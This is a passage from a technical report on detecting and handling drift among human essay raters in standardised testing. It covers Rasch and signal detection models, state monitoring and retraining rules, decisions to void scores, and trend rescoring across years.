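ln(Pₖ ÷ Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − λ − τₖ

Here Pₖ is the probability that the rater gives a score of *k*, θ is the quality of the essay, δ is the difficulty of the task, and λ is the rater's severity. The threshold τₖ is the difficulty of moving from a score of *k* − 1 to a score of *k*. θ, δ, λ, and τₖ are all in logits, the unit of log-odds. If a rater is half a logit more severe, the odds of a score of *k* rather than *k* − 1 are divided by about 1.65.

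This version assumes that a rater's severity never changes. To look for drift, the programme replaces λ with λₜ, a separate severity for each period *t*, such as a day or a week:

ln(Pₖ ÷ Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − λₜ − τₖ

Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 4, the thresholds are −2, 0 and 2, and an essay's quality is 1 logit above the difficulty of the task. A rater has a severity of 0 in the first week. The logarithms of the odds are then 3 for a 2 over a 1, 1 for a 3 over a 2, and −1 for a 4 over a 3. The probabilities of the four scores are therefore in the ratio 1 : e³ : e⁴ : e³, and dividing each number by the total gives the percentages. By the third week, her severity has risen to 0.5, which lowers all three logarithms by 0.5:

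| Score | Week 1 (severity 0) | Week 3 (severity 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 21.0% | 32.3% |
| 3 | 57.0% | 53.2% |
| 4 | 21.0% | 11.9% |
| Average score | 2.98 | 2.74 |

The drift lowers the rater's average score for this essay by only 0.24 points, but if the pass mark is 3, it reduces the student's chance of passing from 78% to 65%. The same drift would hardly affect a student whose essay is 4 logits above the difficulty of the task, whose chance of passing would fall only from 99.8% to 99.4%.

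### How long each period should be

Short periods show when a rater changed, but they contain few papers. If the programme already knows the quality of the papers, the standard error of a rater's severity is approximately:

Standard error ≈ 1 ÷ √(*n* × *v*)

where *n* is the number of papers and *v* is the variance of the scores that the rater would give such a paper. In the example, *v* is 0.46. Ten validity papers give a standard error of 0.47 logits, almost as large as the drift in the example. Fifty papers reduce it to 0.21.

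If 10% of essays are double-scored, about 36 of the essays a rater scores each day are also scored by someone else. Each gives about half as much information as a validity paper, so adding them to the validity papers reduces the standard error for one day from 0.47 to about 0.28.

Weekly severity estimates are more precise than daily ones, but they understate changes that happen midweek. If a rater becomes half a logit more severe from Thursday onward, her estimate for that five-day week rises by only about 0.2 logits. Daily estimates also miss changes within the day. A rater who tires every afternoon and recovers overnight may have the same average every day.

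### Linking raters through shared papers

A rater who gives lower scores than another may be harsher or may have read weaker essays. The model can separate these two explanations only if both raters scored some of the same essays, or if they are connected through other raters by a chain of shared essays.

Suppose raters E and F both score 40 essays, and E's scores average 0.2 points lower than F's. F and G both score another 40, and F's average 0.1 points lower than G's. We can then estimate that E scores about 0.3 points lower than G, although E and G scored none of the same essays. This estimate is less certain than a direct comparison. With the variance from the earlier example, each direct comparison has a standard error of about 0.15 points, and the estimate for E and G has one of about 0.21.

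Links can fail if a programme sends second readings only to members of the same team. The model can then compare raters within each team but not between teams. If we add 0.5 logits to the severity of everyone in one team and 0.5 to the quality of every essay they scored, the model predicts the same scores. To avoid this, the programme can send some second readings to other teams or give all teams the same validity papers.

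Drift was hard to detect in Advanced Placement exams, which American high school students take for college credit, because each essay got only one rating. In *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition*, Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007) had readers score copies of the same benchmark essays during a live scoring session. A panel of very experienced readers had chosen these essays and agreed on their scores beforehand. The researchers also recorded when each reader started and finished each packet of essays, so they could look for changes within a day.

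If the software assigns essays at random, every rater's essays should be about equally good on average, so a programme can also check for drift by comparing a rater's average live score with that of her colleagues on the same day. If live scores have a standard deviation of 0.9 points, the programme would need about 90 of her essays to detect the drop of 0.24 points, with the usual 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a change. She would score that many in half a day. The comparison fails if the software sends essays out school by school, because a rater might then spend a morning on essays from an unusually weak school.

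### When all raters drift together

Shared papers show how raters differ from each other, but they cannot show that everyone has become harsher. Suppose every rater's severity rises from 0 to 0.5 logits in the third week. An essay whose quality is 1 logit above the task's difficulty will now get the same scores that an essay at 0.5 would have got in the first week. Analysts cannot tell from the live scores alone whether the raters have changed or the essays have got worse. They often set the average severity to zero to give the scale a fixed point. If they do this separately for each period, the shared drift disappears from the severity estimates and makes the essays look weaker.

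To detect a shared drift, the programme needs papers that connect the two periods, such as validity papers whose reference scores stay the same, or essays from the first week that raters score again in the third. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, found that they could detect drift from rescored essays only if the analysis took the rescoring design into account.

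### Changes in accuracy and use of the scale

*Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT) using a Rasch multi-faceted rating scale model* (Wolfe, Moulder and Myford, 2001) simulated several kinds of drift to see which ones the Rasch model could detect. Some simulated raters became steadily harsher or more lenient, some used the middle of the scale more or less than before, and some became more accurate with practice or less accurate with fatigue.

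The model identified changes in severity and in use of the middle scores fairly well, particularly when they were moderate or large. It was much worse at detecting practice and fatigue effects, with a better than 50% chance of finding them only when they were very large. False alarms stayed close to the expected rate for every kind of drift. Park reports a criticism that the simulations were unrealistic because each contained only one pattern of drift, whereas real raters may drift in several ways at once.

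Fatigue is probably harder to detect because it doesn't push scores in one direction. Analysts look for it with fit statistics, which measure how surprising a rater's scores are. For each score, they square its difference from the model's predicted score and divide by the predicted variance. The average of these values should be about 1.

In the earlier example, the model's expected score in the first week is 2.98, so a 3 contributes almost nothing to the average. A 1 contributes 1.98² ÷ 0.46, or about 8.5. If the rater's other nine scores contribute an average of 0.8 each, the 1 raises her fit statistic from 0.8 to about 1.6. With so few papers, a high value may come from one misread essay, so the programme should look at the essay before concluding that the rater has become careless.

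*Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (Myford and Wolfe, 2009) looked for rater drift in real scores from the 2002 Advanced Placement English Literature and Composition examination. Some raters' accuracy changed significantly during scoring, while others changed how they used particular scores. Checks that tracked only average severity could have missed both changes. However, statistically significant changes may still be too small to affect many grades.

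### Estimating severity and giving feedback as scoring goes on

In *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, Hoskens and Wilson (2001) tested whether a programme could act on severity estimates while scoring continued. They studied raters of an essay from California's Golden State Examination and estimated each rater's severity in five successive periods, using a model related to the Rasch model. They gave the results to table leaders, who interpreted them and reported back to the raters.

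The harshest raters became less harsh and the most lenient became less lenient, but Park reports that a controlled comparison did not support the conclusion that the feedback had worked. Chance can produce a similar pattern. Suppose raters' true severities have a standard deviation of 0.3 logits and the estimates have a standard error of 0.2. A rater with a first estimate of 0.6 would then have a true severity of about 0.42 on average, because unusually high estimates tend to be partly the result of measurement error. Her next estimate would probably be lower even if she received no feedback.

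Park reports that Wilson and Case had earlier estimated severity in half-day periods and found that they could give raters understandable feedback that often. Raters still drifted, and the feedback helped some more than others. Both studies show that a programme can estimate severity during scoring, but they give little reason to expect that telling raters about drift will stop it.

### Using the previous period's severity

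Estimating each period separately wastes information, since a rater who was accurate on Monday is unlikely to be extremely harsh on Tuesday. A newer version of the Rasch model assumes that her severity in each period follows a normal distribution centred on her severity in the period before:

λₜ ~ N(λₜ₋₁, σ)

Each rater has her own standard deviation, σ, which is small if her severity is stable and large if it jumps around.

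Suppose the programme knows that a rater's severity was 0 on Monday. Tuesday's ten validity papers, taken alone, suggest that it is now 0.6, with a standard error of 0.47. If σ is 0.15, the new papers get a weight of 0.15² ÷ (0.15² + 0.47²), or about 9%, and the estimate for Tuesday is only 0.06. If σ is 0.5, the weight is 53% and the estimate is 0.32. The model therefore attributes most of an unusual result to chance when the rater is usually stable, and more of it to a real change in severity when the rater is erratic.

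In a test of this model, ten raters scored essays by 134 Japanese university students over four days, reading a quarter of the essays each day. Other raters were told to become harsher every day, to become more lenient every day, or to alternate. The model detected all three patterns, as well as noticeable drift in four of the ten ordinary raters. But deliberate drift is probably easier to detect than accidental drift.

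In simulations with five or ten raters, the link between periods reduced the average error in severity estimates by 0.08 on the model's severity scale when every rater scored every essay, and by 0.12 when only two raters scored each one. The larger reduction with two raters is encouraging for state tests, where most essays have one or two readers. However, the same model generated the simulated data, so its assumptions were true by design. In practice, a stable rater might suddenly change after misunderstanding a new instruction, and the model would need several days of unusual scores before its estimate reflected the change.

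### The signal detection model

The ordinary Rasch model assumes that all raters are equally good at telling strong essays from weak ones. Park also used a signal detection model, which estimates this ability separately for each rater. It assumes that every essay belongs to one of several hidden classes, one for each score, and that a rater perceives an essay's class with some error. She then compares her impression with a set of cut-offs. If the classes are numbered from 0 upwards:

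P(score of *k* or lower) = F(cₖ − *d* × class)

Here F is the logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ). The cut-off cₖ separates a score of *k* from the next higher one, and *d* is the distance between neighbouring classes in the rater's perception. A rater whose cut-offs all rise has become more severe, and one whose *d* falls has become worse at telling the classes apart.

Suppose *d* is 4 and the cut-offs lie halfway between the classes. A rater then gives the right score to 76% of essays in a middle class. If all her cut-offs rise by 1, this falls to 68%, and most of her errors are too low. If the cut-offs stay halfway between the classes but *d* falls to 2, she scores only 46% correctly, and her errors are equally likely to be too high or too low.

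Park applied the model to the teacher certification test, following 32 raters who had each worked on at least six of seven administrations. Between 3,326 and 10,659 people took the test each time. Most raters' severity stayed fairly constant, and the signal detection model showed no overall trend. These results are for changes between administrations, so they don't show whether raters drifted within each one.

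He also simulated raters whose cut-offs or perception changed. Changes in severity had little effect on how accurately the model classified essays, while changes in *d* had a larger effect. Severity drift could matter more in an ordinary testing programme that reports raters' original scores, because Park fitted the model separately to each scoring occasion, which let it adjust to the new cut-offs. The simulated changes also differed in size. In two of the three severity conditions, the cut-offs of six of the ten raters moved by 1, whereas the change in *d* doubled its average value from 2 to 4.

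### How large drift is and whether it changes results

Individual raters often drift measurably, but the average across all raters tends to change much less. Park describes a study by Congdon and McQueen in which 16 raters scored the work of 8,285 elementary school students over seven days. Severity differed significantly between raters and from day to day for the same rater. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* found no change in the accuracy of its raters as a group.

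Experience doesn't seem to prevent drift. In Leckie and Baird's *Rater effects on essay scoring* (2011), novices, experienced raters and team leaders scored an English essay with similar accuracy and changed similarly over time, according to Palermo's review in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*. Programmes therefore have little reason to exempt team leaders from monitoring.

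Sometimes a whole group of examiners does drift in one direction. *DRIFT happens, sometimes* examined five administrations of a 12-station medical skills examination. Candidates scored earlier appeared to gain an advantage, which fits with examiners becoming progressively harsher.

Drift can still have little effect on reported scores. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* summarises research on drift in a state-style testing programme over a longer period. Essay raters became slightly more severe on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The combined effect on students was less than one point on reporting scales that covered 432 to 582 points. The result is reassuring about average scores, although the company has an interest in showing its scores are stable.

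Drift can considerably harm individual students while barely changing the average score. Suppose one rater in 20 becomes half a logit harsher for one week of a four-week season. On a question with 74,000 answers, this affects about 925 essays and lowers the overall average by only 0.003 points. But if all 925 were like the essay in the Rasch example, about 120 students would fail who would otherwise have passed. The real number would probably be lower, since many essays are further from the pass mark.

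*Reliability of Advanced Placement Examinations* (Bridgeman, Morgan and Wang, 1996) found that raters' inconsistency appeared to be a much greater problem than systematic severity. If this is also true of other tests, a programme that monitors only severity misses the more important kind of error.

A programme could also adjust scores for drift after the raters have finished. *Making Essay Test Scores Fairer With Statistics* (Braun and Wainer, 1989) describes such an adjustment for Advanced Placement essays, meant to make grades depend less on who read an essay and when. These adjustments need recent estimates of rater severity. *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework* (Harik, Clauser and colleagues, 2009) tested how long such estimates remained useful on a clinical skills examination for American medical licensing. According to Park, adjustments worked within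 one or two months, but estimates five or six months old were ineffective or even made scores worse.

A single adjustment for the whole season can also be wrong in every week of it. If a rater's severity is 0 for two weeks and 0.5 for the next two, her average is 0.25. Adjusting all her scores by that amount would make the early ones too generous and leave the later ones too harsh.

### Choosing a method

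The following table compares the methods for the rater in the Rasch example, who becomes half a logit harsher. She scores 200 essays a day, including ten validity papers and 36 essays that another rater also scores. The times assume a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing the change:

| Method | Data needed | Time to notice the change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running average on validity papers | Reference scores | About 5 days | Depends on the mix of papers and misses errors that cancel out |
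| Average live score compared with colleagues | Random distribution of essays | About half a day | Misses drift that all raters share |
| Rasch model with separate periods | Validity papers and double-scored essays that link the raters | About 2 days | Gives noisy estimates when periods are short |
| Rasch model with connected periods | The same | Depends on how stable the rater has been | Reacts slowly when a stable rater changes suddenly |
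| Signal detection model | Many essays with two or more scores | Park analysed whole administrations | Needs a lot of data for each rater |

The running average takes longer to detect the drop here than the 1.7 days in the validity-paper example, because it is smaller and the scores vary more. The Rasch model is faster only because it uses the double-scored essays as well as the validity papers. It also adjusts for differences between the papers that each rater read.

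A programme could compare raters' average live scores every day and run a Rasch model every few days, using validity papers to check whether everyone has drifted. When a daily comparison flags a rater, the programme should look at the essays that rater recently scored before doing anything else. With Rhode Island's 388 raters, a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 19 people at each check even if nobody's scoring had changed.

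## Retraining, stopping and removing raters

When a check flags a rater, the programme has to find out whether there is a real problem with her scoring. It also has to decide whether to let her keep scoring in the meantime, and what to do about the essays she has already scored.

### From a warning to removal

The Rhode Island Department of Education reports that in 2025, a rater whose validity results had slipped first got an automatic message. It told her that her accuracy was below average or unsatisfactory and that her team leader would help her, and it advised her to pause and review the training materials. The scoring leadership then looked for mistakes in her recent work and showed them to her with the correct scores. If she still didn't improve, they removed her from that question but let her continue with others she scored well.

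Massachusetts and England used similar steps with different rules:

| | Rhode Island, 2025 | Massachusetts, 2017 | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to act | Poor results on validity papers or double-scored essays | Less than 70% exact agreement, or less than 90% exact or adjacent, in a day | Seeds marked outside tolerance, or a poor sample of marking |
| First response | Warning, pause and coaching | Stop and retraining | Stop and further training |
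| Scores already given | Voided for the affected period | Voided for the shift | Left alone, adjusted or re-marked |
| Removal | After coaching fails | At the third failure on a question | At the exam board's discretion |

Massachusetts had the most exact rules. On the high school and science MCAS tests, it combined each rater's results on five recalibration papers in the morning with results from at least ten read-behinds during the day. A rater whose combined results were below the standard had to stop and see a supervisor. Senior staff could let her resume, and supervisors then checked more of her work. If she was still below the standard at the end of the day, scoring leadership voided her scores from that shift and sent the essays to other raters.

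English exam boards have more freedom. Ofqual's *Marking and moderation* explains that they can stop an examiner from marking, either permanently or until she has had more training. At the Welsh exam board WJEC, an examiner who fails too many seeds discusses the problem with a senior examiner, then has to mark further items before she can return to live marking. The board may also stop her marking particular questions. Her record affects whether the board invites her back for the next exam series.

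### Using read-behinds to find the problem

Validity papers can show that a rater is inaccurate, but there are usually too few of them to show why. Suppose a rater has mis-scored four of her last ten. Her team leader could re-score 30 of her recent essays and find that nearly all her errors are on short ones, or that she lowers scores for idea development because of bad spelling. The team leader then knows which anchor papers to review with her.

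In Rhode Island, if many of a rater's essays contained the same scoring error, the leaders sent her a representative sample of them and corrected the other scores themselves. Massachusetts supervisors re-scored at least ten essays a day for each accurate rater and more for less accurate ones. If the two scores differed by even one point, the supervisor's score became final. In grades 3 to 8, Pearson aimed to re-score 5% of each rater's work. It re-scored more for raters whose accuracy on validity papers was close to the minimum, so that supervisors could help them before they failed.

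Read-behinds are less suitable for deciding whether a rater has met a fixed standard, because team leaders also make mistakes. In the earlier model of double scoring, a rater and a team leader who are each 80% accurate would agree exactly on only 66% of essays if neither saw the other's score. If the rater had ten read-behinds a day and needed exact agreement on at least seven, she would fail on 46% of days. If the team leader can see her score, their agreement will probably be too high instead, since people tend to keep a score they have seen. MCAS used validity papers as the main daily measure wherever a question had them, which seems right.

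### How often a good rater fails

Even with perfect reference scores, good raters will sometimes fail a daily standard. If a rater with a true accuracy of 80% needs at least seven exact matches on ten daily checks, she will fall short by chance on 12% of days. Over ten days, she has a 72% chance of at least one failure and an 11% chance of three or more. Under the Massachusetts rule, a third failure would end her work on the question.

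A rater with a true accuracy of 60% would fail on 62% of days and has a 99% chance of at least three failures in ten days. So a limit of three failures separates the two raters fairly well over ten days, but less well over 20 days, when the good rater has a 44% chance of reaching the limit. A programme could reduce this risk by ignoring failures more than a week or two old.

Adding a few checks doesn't necessarily help. Massachusetts used at least 15 a day, and 70% of 15 is 10.5, so a rater with 15 checks needed 11 matches. With accurate reference scores, the good rater would get fewer than 11 on 16% of days, failing more often than with ten checks and seven matches required.

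False alarms also take up supervisors' time. If Rhode Island had applied the ten-check rule to its 388 raters, and all of them were 80% accurate, about 47 would have failed each day, or two per supervisor. Good supervisors can be hard to find. When two groups of American states needed 42,000 scorers for their new tests in 2015, a former Michigan testing official worried more about supervisors than scorers, telling Gewertz (2015), in *Thousands of Scorers Take On the Common-Core Tests*, that good ones "may be few and far between."

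Weak raters are hard to identify even with far more than ten papers each. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* analyzed 1,329 raters, who scored an average of 485 validity papers each. It found 273 raters clearly more accurate than average and 221 clearly less accurate, but could not distinguish the other 835 from average. Accuracy also varied from day to day, which makes low daily scores more common. A rater whose true accuracy alternates between 70% and 90% averages 80%, but will fail the ten-check test on 18% of days.

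### Pooling days and using two thresholds

A programme can reduce false alarms by judging several days together, or by setting one threshold for a warning and a lower one for stopping the rater. The following table compares five rules for raters who score 200 essays and get ten checks a day. It assumes that whenever the programme stops a rater, it voids everything she has scored since her last judgement. The good rater is 80% accurate and the weak rater is 60% accurate:

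| Rule for stopping a rater | Good rater: chance of a stop in ten days | Good rater: essays voided in ten days | Weak rater: essays that stand before her first stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 7 matches out of 10, judged daily | 72% | 240 | 120 |
| Warning below 7 out of 10, stop below 5, judged daily | 6% | 13 | 1,000 |
| Ten more checks the same day if below 7, then stop below 14 out of 20 | 41% | 100 | 150 |
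| Fewer than 14 out of 20, judged every two days | 36% | 170 | 130 |
| Fewer than 35 out of 50, judged every five days | 6% | 60 | 110 |

The lower threshold for stopping protects the good rater but lets the weak rater score for about five days on average before her first stop. Unless the warning makes her more accurate, the programme will release about 1,000 of her scores.

Judging raters every five days looks best in the table, but only because the programme holds back a week's scores and can void all of them. When the programme catches the weak rater, others must re-score 1,000 essays instead of 200. If it voided only her last day, about 900 of the scores she gave before she was first stopped would stand, including about 180 more wrong ones than a good rater would have given. She would also go without help for a week.

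Giving extra checks after a bad day seems a better compromise. It cuts the good rater's daily false stops by more than half and lets only about 30 more of the weak rater's scores stand. The good rater needs the extra checks on only 12% of days. The programme should hold back the day's scores until the extra checks are complete, and hide the check essays among live ones so that the rater doesn't take special care. Ofqual describes a similar approach to coursework marked by teachers. If a moderator can't tell from the first sample whether a school's marking is accurate, they look at more of it.

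Pearson also gave raters in Massachusetts a second chance, at least at first. It warned a rater who fell below the standard after ten or more validity papers. If she had not improved after five more, the software locked her out until she passed a separate ten-paper test. She needed 70% exact agreement "and/or" 90% exact or adjacent agreement. If "or" applied, a rater could pass with no exact matches if all her scores were within a point.

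After that, the software checked her again every ten validity papers, and if one result fell below the standard, Pearson removed her from the project and reset all her scores. If each check covered only the latest ten papers and required seven matches, a rater with 80% accuracy would have a 47% chance of failing at least one of her next five checks. Pearson could then void weeks of good work because of one unlucky set of papers.

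### Why retraining looks better than it is

A rater who fails a daily check will probably do better the next day even if nobody helps her, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. On the days when an 80% accurate rater gets fewer than seven matches out of ten, she averages about 5.7. The next day, she can expect eight. Her accuracy hasn't changed, but her supervisor might credit the talk they had that morning.

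It also happens when some raters really are weak. Suppose a programme has 80 raters with 80% accuracy and 20 with 60% accuracy. On a typical day, about ten of the good raters and 12 of the weak ones fail the ten-check test. These 22 match the reference score on 53% of papers that day and on 69% the next, without any retraining. About 13 of them pass the next day, including about five of the weak raters. If the programme had given all 22 a retraining session that had no effect, and counted the 13 as successes, it would conclude that the session had worked for about 60% of them.

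A programme could measure the effect of retraining by randomly assigning flagged raters to retraining or a short break, then comparing the two groups on new validity papers. It would have to hold back both groups' scores during the trial.

### What studies find about feedback and retraining

*Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy* (Attali, 2020) provides the best evidence for frequent feedback. In two experiments, immediate feedback on about a quarter of the responses they scored made newly trained raters more accurate than a control group that got none. The feedback was either a written explanation of the correct score or a structured form listing the response's strengths and weaknesses, and the form worked at least as well.

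Attali's method also avoids much of the work of preparing feedback. The software selects some responses during ordinary scoring, collects scores and explanations from a group of raters, and gives everyone else a summary of them as feedback. As with recalibration sets drawn from live scoring, the feedback could spread a mistake that the whole group shares, so senior staff should check a sample of the summaries. The experiments tested new raters, not raters who had failed a check, so they don't show that retraining helps raters who are already struggling.

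Some of the benefit of retraining may come from practice. *Rater training*, a study in a personnel-selection journal, used a more rigorous control group than earlier research. It found that repeated practice ratings alone made raters more accurate, and that feedback on the practice improved accuracy further. According to *Feedback on teachers' text assessment*, earlier courses for people who score students' writing usually mixed practice texts, feedback, discussions with experts and videos, without comparing feedback with practice alone. It is therefore hard to tell which parts to keep in a short retraining session.

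Experienced examiners may gain less. Baird, Greatorex and Bell (2010), in *What makes marking reliable*, ran two experiments with British examiners. In one, some examiners got example scripts and feedback on how they had marked them. In the other, some examiners missed the meeting where the rest discussed the mark scheme. Neither the scripts and feedback nor the meeting made marking more reliable. *Must examiners meet in order to standardise their marking* adds that the meetings, held with experienced history examiners, took two forms and that neither helped. In some, the examiners agreed on a common interpretation of the mark scheme, and in others the principal examiner tried to impose his own.

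These examiners had not failed a check either, and they may already have been about as consistent as the mark scheme allowed. An examiner who has misunderstood one rule could still benefit a lot from a short conversation about it.

Hoskens and Wilson came closest to testing retraining during live scoring. They believed their comparison with a control group failed because of contamination among the table leaders. A future trial should therefore assign whole teams to each condition, so that no leader works with both groups.

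On this evidence, frequent feedback for new raters seems worthwhile, but programmes should not assume that a retrained rater is accurate again. She should return to live scoring with extra hidden checks, and the programme should judge her only on papers she scores after retraining.

### Adjusting scores or voiding them

Adjusting a consistently severe examiner's marks works only if the exam board knows the size of her error fairly well. At WJEC, when examiners mark whole scripts in the traditional way, a senior examiner reviews 25 scripts from the first third of each examiner's work. Suppose an examiner is 3 marks too severe on average, and her differences from the senior examiner have a standard deviation of 4 marks. The estimate from 25 scripts has a standard error of 4 ÷ √25, or 0.8 marks, so the board might plausibly estimate her severity at anything from about 1.4 to 4.6 marks. WJEC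 can also adjust only part of the mark range, which helps when an examiner is harsh on good scripts but accurate on weak ones. However, fewer of the 25 scripts are then relevant to the adjustment.

Adjustment is much less useful on the short scales of American state tests. The rater in the earlier example was 0.3 points too severe on average. She gave the right score to 60% of essays, scored 35% one point too low and scored 5% one point too high. Nobody can add 0.3 points to a whole-number score, and adding a full point to every score would reduce her accuracy from 60% to 35%. A statistical model can use the fraction when it estimates a student's overall result, but a programme that reports raters' original scores must have the essays read again.

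### How far back voiding should reach

The programme should void a rater's scores back to the point where her accuracy probably fell, which may be well before the day she failed a check. Massachusetts voided the scores from the shift, Pearson reset all the scores of a rater it removed, and Rhode Island voided scores from the "impacted time frame". Rhode Island's approach is the most sensible, but it requires the programme to work out when the problem started.

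Suppose a rater's accuracy fell from 80% to 60% at the start of one of five working days, and each day was equally likely beforehand. A 60% accurate rater is twice as likely as an 80% accurate one to miss a paper (40% compared with 20%), and three quarters as likely to match it. Multiplying these ratios for every validity paper gives the chance that her accuracy had already fallen on each day:

| Day | Matches out of ten | Chance that her accuracy had already fallen |
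|---|---|---|
| Monday | 8 | 2% |
| Tuesday | 9 | 8% |
| Wednesday | 7 | 49% |
| Thursday | 6 | 87% |
| Friday | 5 | 100% (by assumption) |

With a daily pass mark of seven out of ten, the programme would void her scores from Thursday and Friday and keep those from Wednesday. But both kinds of rater are about equally likely to get seven, so her result on Wednesday is little evidence of whether her scores that day were good.

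Voiding good work can make scores slightly less accurate. Suppose the raters who re-score her essays are 75% accurate. Re-scoring her 200 essays from Wednesday would add about 30 correct scores if her accuracy had fallen to 60% that day, but remove about 10 if it was still 80%. On accuracy alone, voiding is worthwhile if there is more than a 25% chance that her accuracy had fallen. In this example, the programme should void Wednesday's scores but keep Tuesday's. If it can't afford 200 more readings, senior staff could first re-score 30 or 40 of Wednesday's essays without seeing her scores.

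If read-behinds show that a rater misjudges only very short essays, the programme can void just those scores and send the essays to other raters, going back to her first day if necessary. This leaves fewer essays to rescore than voiding several whole days would, and it also finds errors from days when her overall accuracy looked normal.

The programme should also recalculate other raters' results after voiding her scores. A colleague who double-scored many essays with her may have a low agreement rate only because her scores were wrong, and he could face retraining under a rule like the one in Massachusetts.

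## Keeping scores comparable from year to year

A state can tell whether its students write better than last year's only if raters apply the same standard in both years. Checks within one season can't show whether they do. Double scoring can't detect a change that all raters share. Neither can validity papers that senior staff chose and scored this year, because those scores reflect this year's standard. If everyone, including senior staff, expects slightly more from an essay that earns a 3 than they did last year, average scores will fall and the state will conclude that its students write worse.

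Trend rescoring can reveal such a change. This year's raters score some of last year's papers, mixed in with the live ones, and the programme compares the new scores with the old. The papers haven't changed, so if the programme accounts for how it selected them, a consistent difference in scores comes from the raters.

### How trend rescoring works

Trend rescoring needs a question that students answer in both years. The programme keeps a sample of the first year's answers and their scores. In the second year, raters train with the same rubric, anchor papers and scoring notes, and the software adds the old answers to their queues. As with validity papers, the old answers have to look like live ones, which is difficult if students have switched from handwriting to typing.

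In 2017, MCAS included 200 old answers for each written question that it used for equating. Equating puts scores from different years on the same scale by comparing how students did on questions that appeared in both years' tests. If raters have become harsher on a shared question, this year's students look weaker than they are. Equating then lowers all students' reported scores, even for those whose essays got the right score.

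A programme can avoid this by equating on multiple-choice questions alone. Massachusetts did not use written answers to equate its English and mathematics tests in grades 3 to 8, so it did not rescore old papers for those tests. But the Center for Assessment (2021) warns that any change in how well students answer written questions is then "equated out". If students' writing improved but their multiple-choice results didn't, the reported trend would show no improvement.

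If raters are right 75% of the time, as in the double-scoring model, a random sample of 200 papers gives an 80% chance of detecting an average shift as small as about 0.12 points. If 50 raters split the sample, each scores only four papers, so it measures the group's shift but provides little information about any one rater.

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tracks student achievement across the United States, works on a larger scale. In 2022, 231 raters scored about 1.5 million reading answers, according to the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs NAEP. For questions from an earlier assessment, the software also gives raters a pool of old answers to rescore, sometimes years after the first scoring. In 2020, for example, raters rescored answers that nine-year-olds had written in 2012 (NCES, *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement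 for the Constructed-Response Items*).

NAEP also tries to prevent the standard from shifting. According to NCES, after each assessment staff record how they handled unusual answers, so that later trainers know what they decided. NCES's *Calibration of Scoring Raters* (2007) describes teams scoring short practice sets after any break longer than 15 minutes. For questions from earlier years, these sets contain old answers and their original scores. A programme that uses such sets should measure drift on answers that raters haven't practised on.

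### Deciding whether the standard has moved

NAEP compares how often this year's raters match the old scores with how often the earlier raters matched each other. According to NCES, the two rates should be within 8 percent of each other on questions with two or three score points and within 10 percent on those with four to six (NCES presumably means percentage points).

This is a weak check on severity. In the double-scoring model, raters agree with each other on 59% of papers. If next year's raters all scored 0.3 points too low on average, like the severe rater in the validity-paper example, they would match the old scores on 50% of papers. That drop of 9 percentage points is within the limit for an essay question, so these raters would pass the check.

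The average difference between old and new scores would show the shift. NCES's *t statistics* describes an older NAEP procedure that divided this average by its standard error. For the harsher raters, *t* would be about −5.7 with 200 papers. If *t* was below −1.5 or above 1.5, raters had to stop until the trainer and supervisor had a plan. NCES accepted that about 15% of comparisons would fail by chance. That seems reasonable if a false alarm leads only to a short discussion, but not if it leads to rescoring thousands of answers.

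### The sampling trap

A programme often chooses old papers by their first-year scores, for example 50 at each score, because a random sample might contain too few top-scoring papers to show whether raters still recognise them. But choosing papers this way can make the standard appear to change when it hasn't.

Suppose 10,000 students answer a hard question scored from 1 to 4. Of their answers, 5,000 deserve a 1, 3,000 a 2, 1,500 a 3 and 500 a 4. Raters score an answer one point too low 10% of the time and one point too high 10% of the time, but never below 1 or above 4. In the first year, they give a 4 to 600 answers, of which 450 deserve it and 150 deserve a 3. When equally accurate raters score those 600 again, most of the 150 get the 3 they deserve. A few of the 450 also get a 3 by mistake, and the average for the 600 falls from 4 to 3.68.

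The same thing happens in reverse at the bottom of the scale:

| First-year score | Answers | Average when scored again | Papers in a proportional sample of 200 | Papers in a balanced sample of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,800 | 1.16 | 96 | 50 |
| 2 | 3,050 | 1.90 | 61 | 50 |
| 3 | 1,550 | 2.84 | 31 | 50 |
| 4 | 600 | 3.68 | 12 | 50 |
| Average change in score | | | 0 | −0.11 |

In the proportional sample, the rises and falls cancel out. The balanced sample has far more high-scoring papers than the live work, so the average falls by 0.11 points even though nobody's standard has changed. The expected *t* is about −2.7, which looks like strong evidence of harsher scoring. A larger sample would make the mistake more likely, because the false shift would stay the same size while its standard error shrank. On an easy question with few low scores, a balanced sample would make raters look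 more lenient.

Agreement statistics have the same problem. McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova (2023), in *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring*, give an example of a question scored 0 or 1, on which 80% of first-year answers got a 1. The raters' standard stays the same in every row:

| Share of old papers that first scored 1 | Share that score 1 again or for the first time | Exact agreement | Kappa |
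|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, as in the first year | 80% | 84% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 85% | 87% | 0.41 |
| 70% | 75% | 81% | 0.53 |

On a question with only two possible scores, kappa equals quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). When 90% of the old papers were originally given a 1, exact agreement rises and kappa falls, so a programme could reach opposite conclusions depending on whether it used exact agreement or kappa.

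### Correcting for the sampling

*Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) traced the problem to the statistical model behind the usual tests. Those tests assume multinomial sampling, in which the programme draws papers at random and the scores from both years are free to vary. But a programme that takes 50 papers at each first-year score fixes in advance how many papers have each of those scores. The correct model is product-multinomial, which treats the papers at each first-year score as a separate sample. Using the wrong model can also hide real drift. According to McClellan and colleagues, the 2022 study found that with some samples the test had almost no chance of detecting it.

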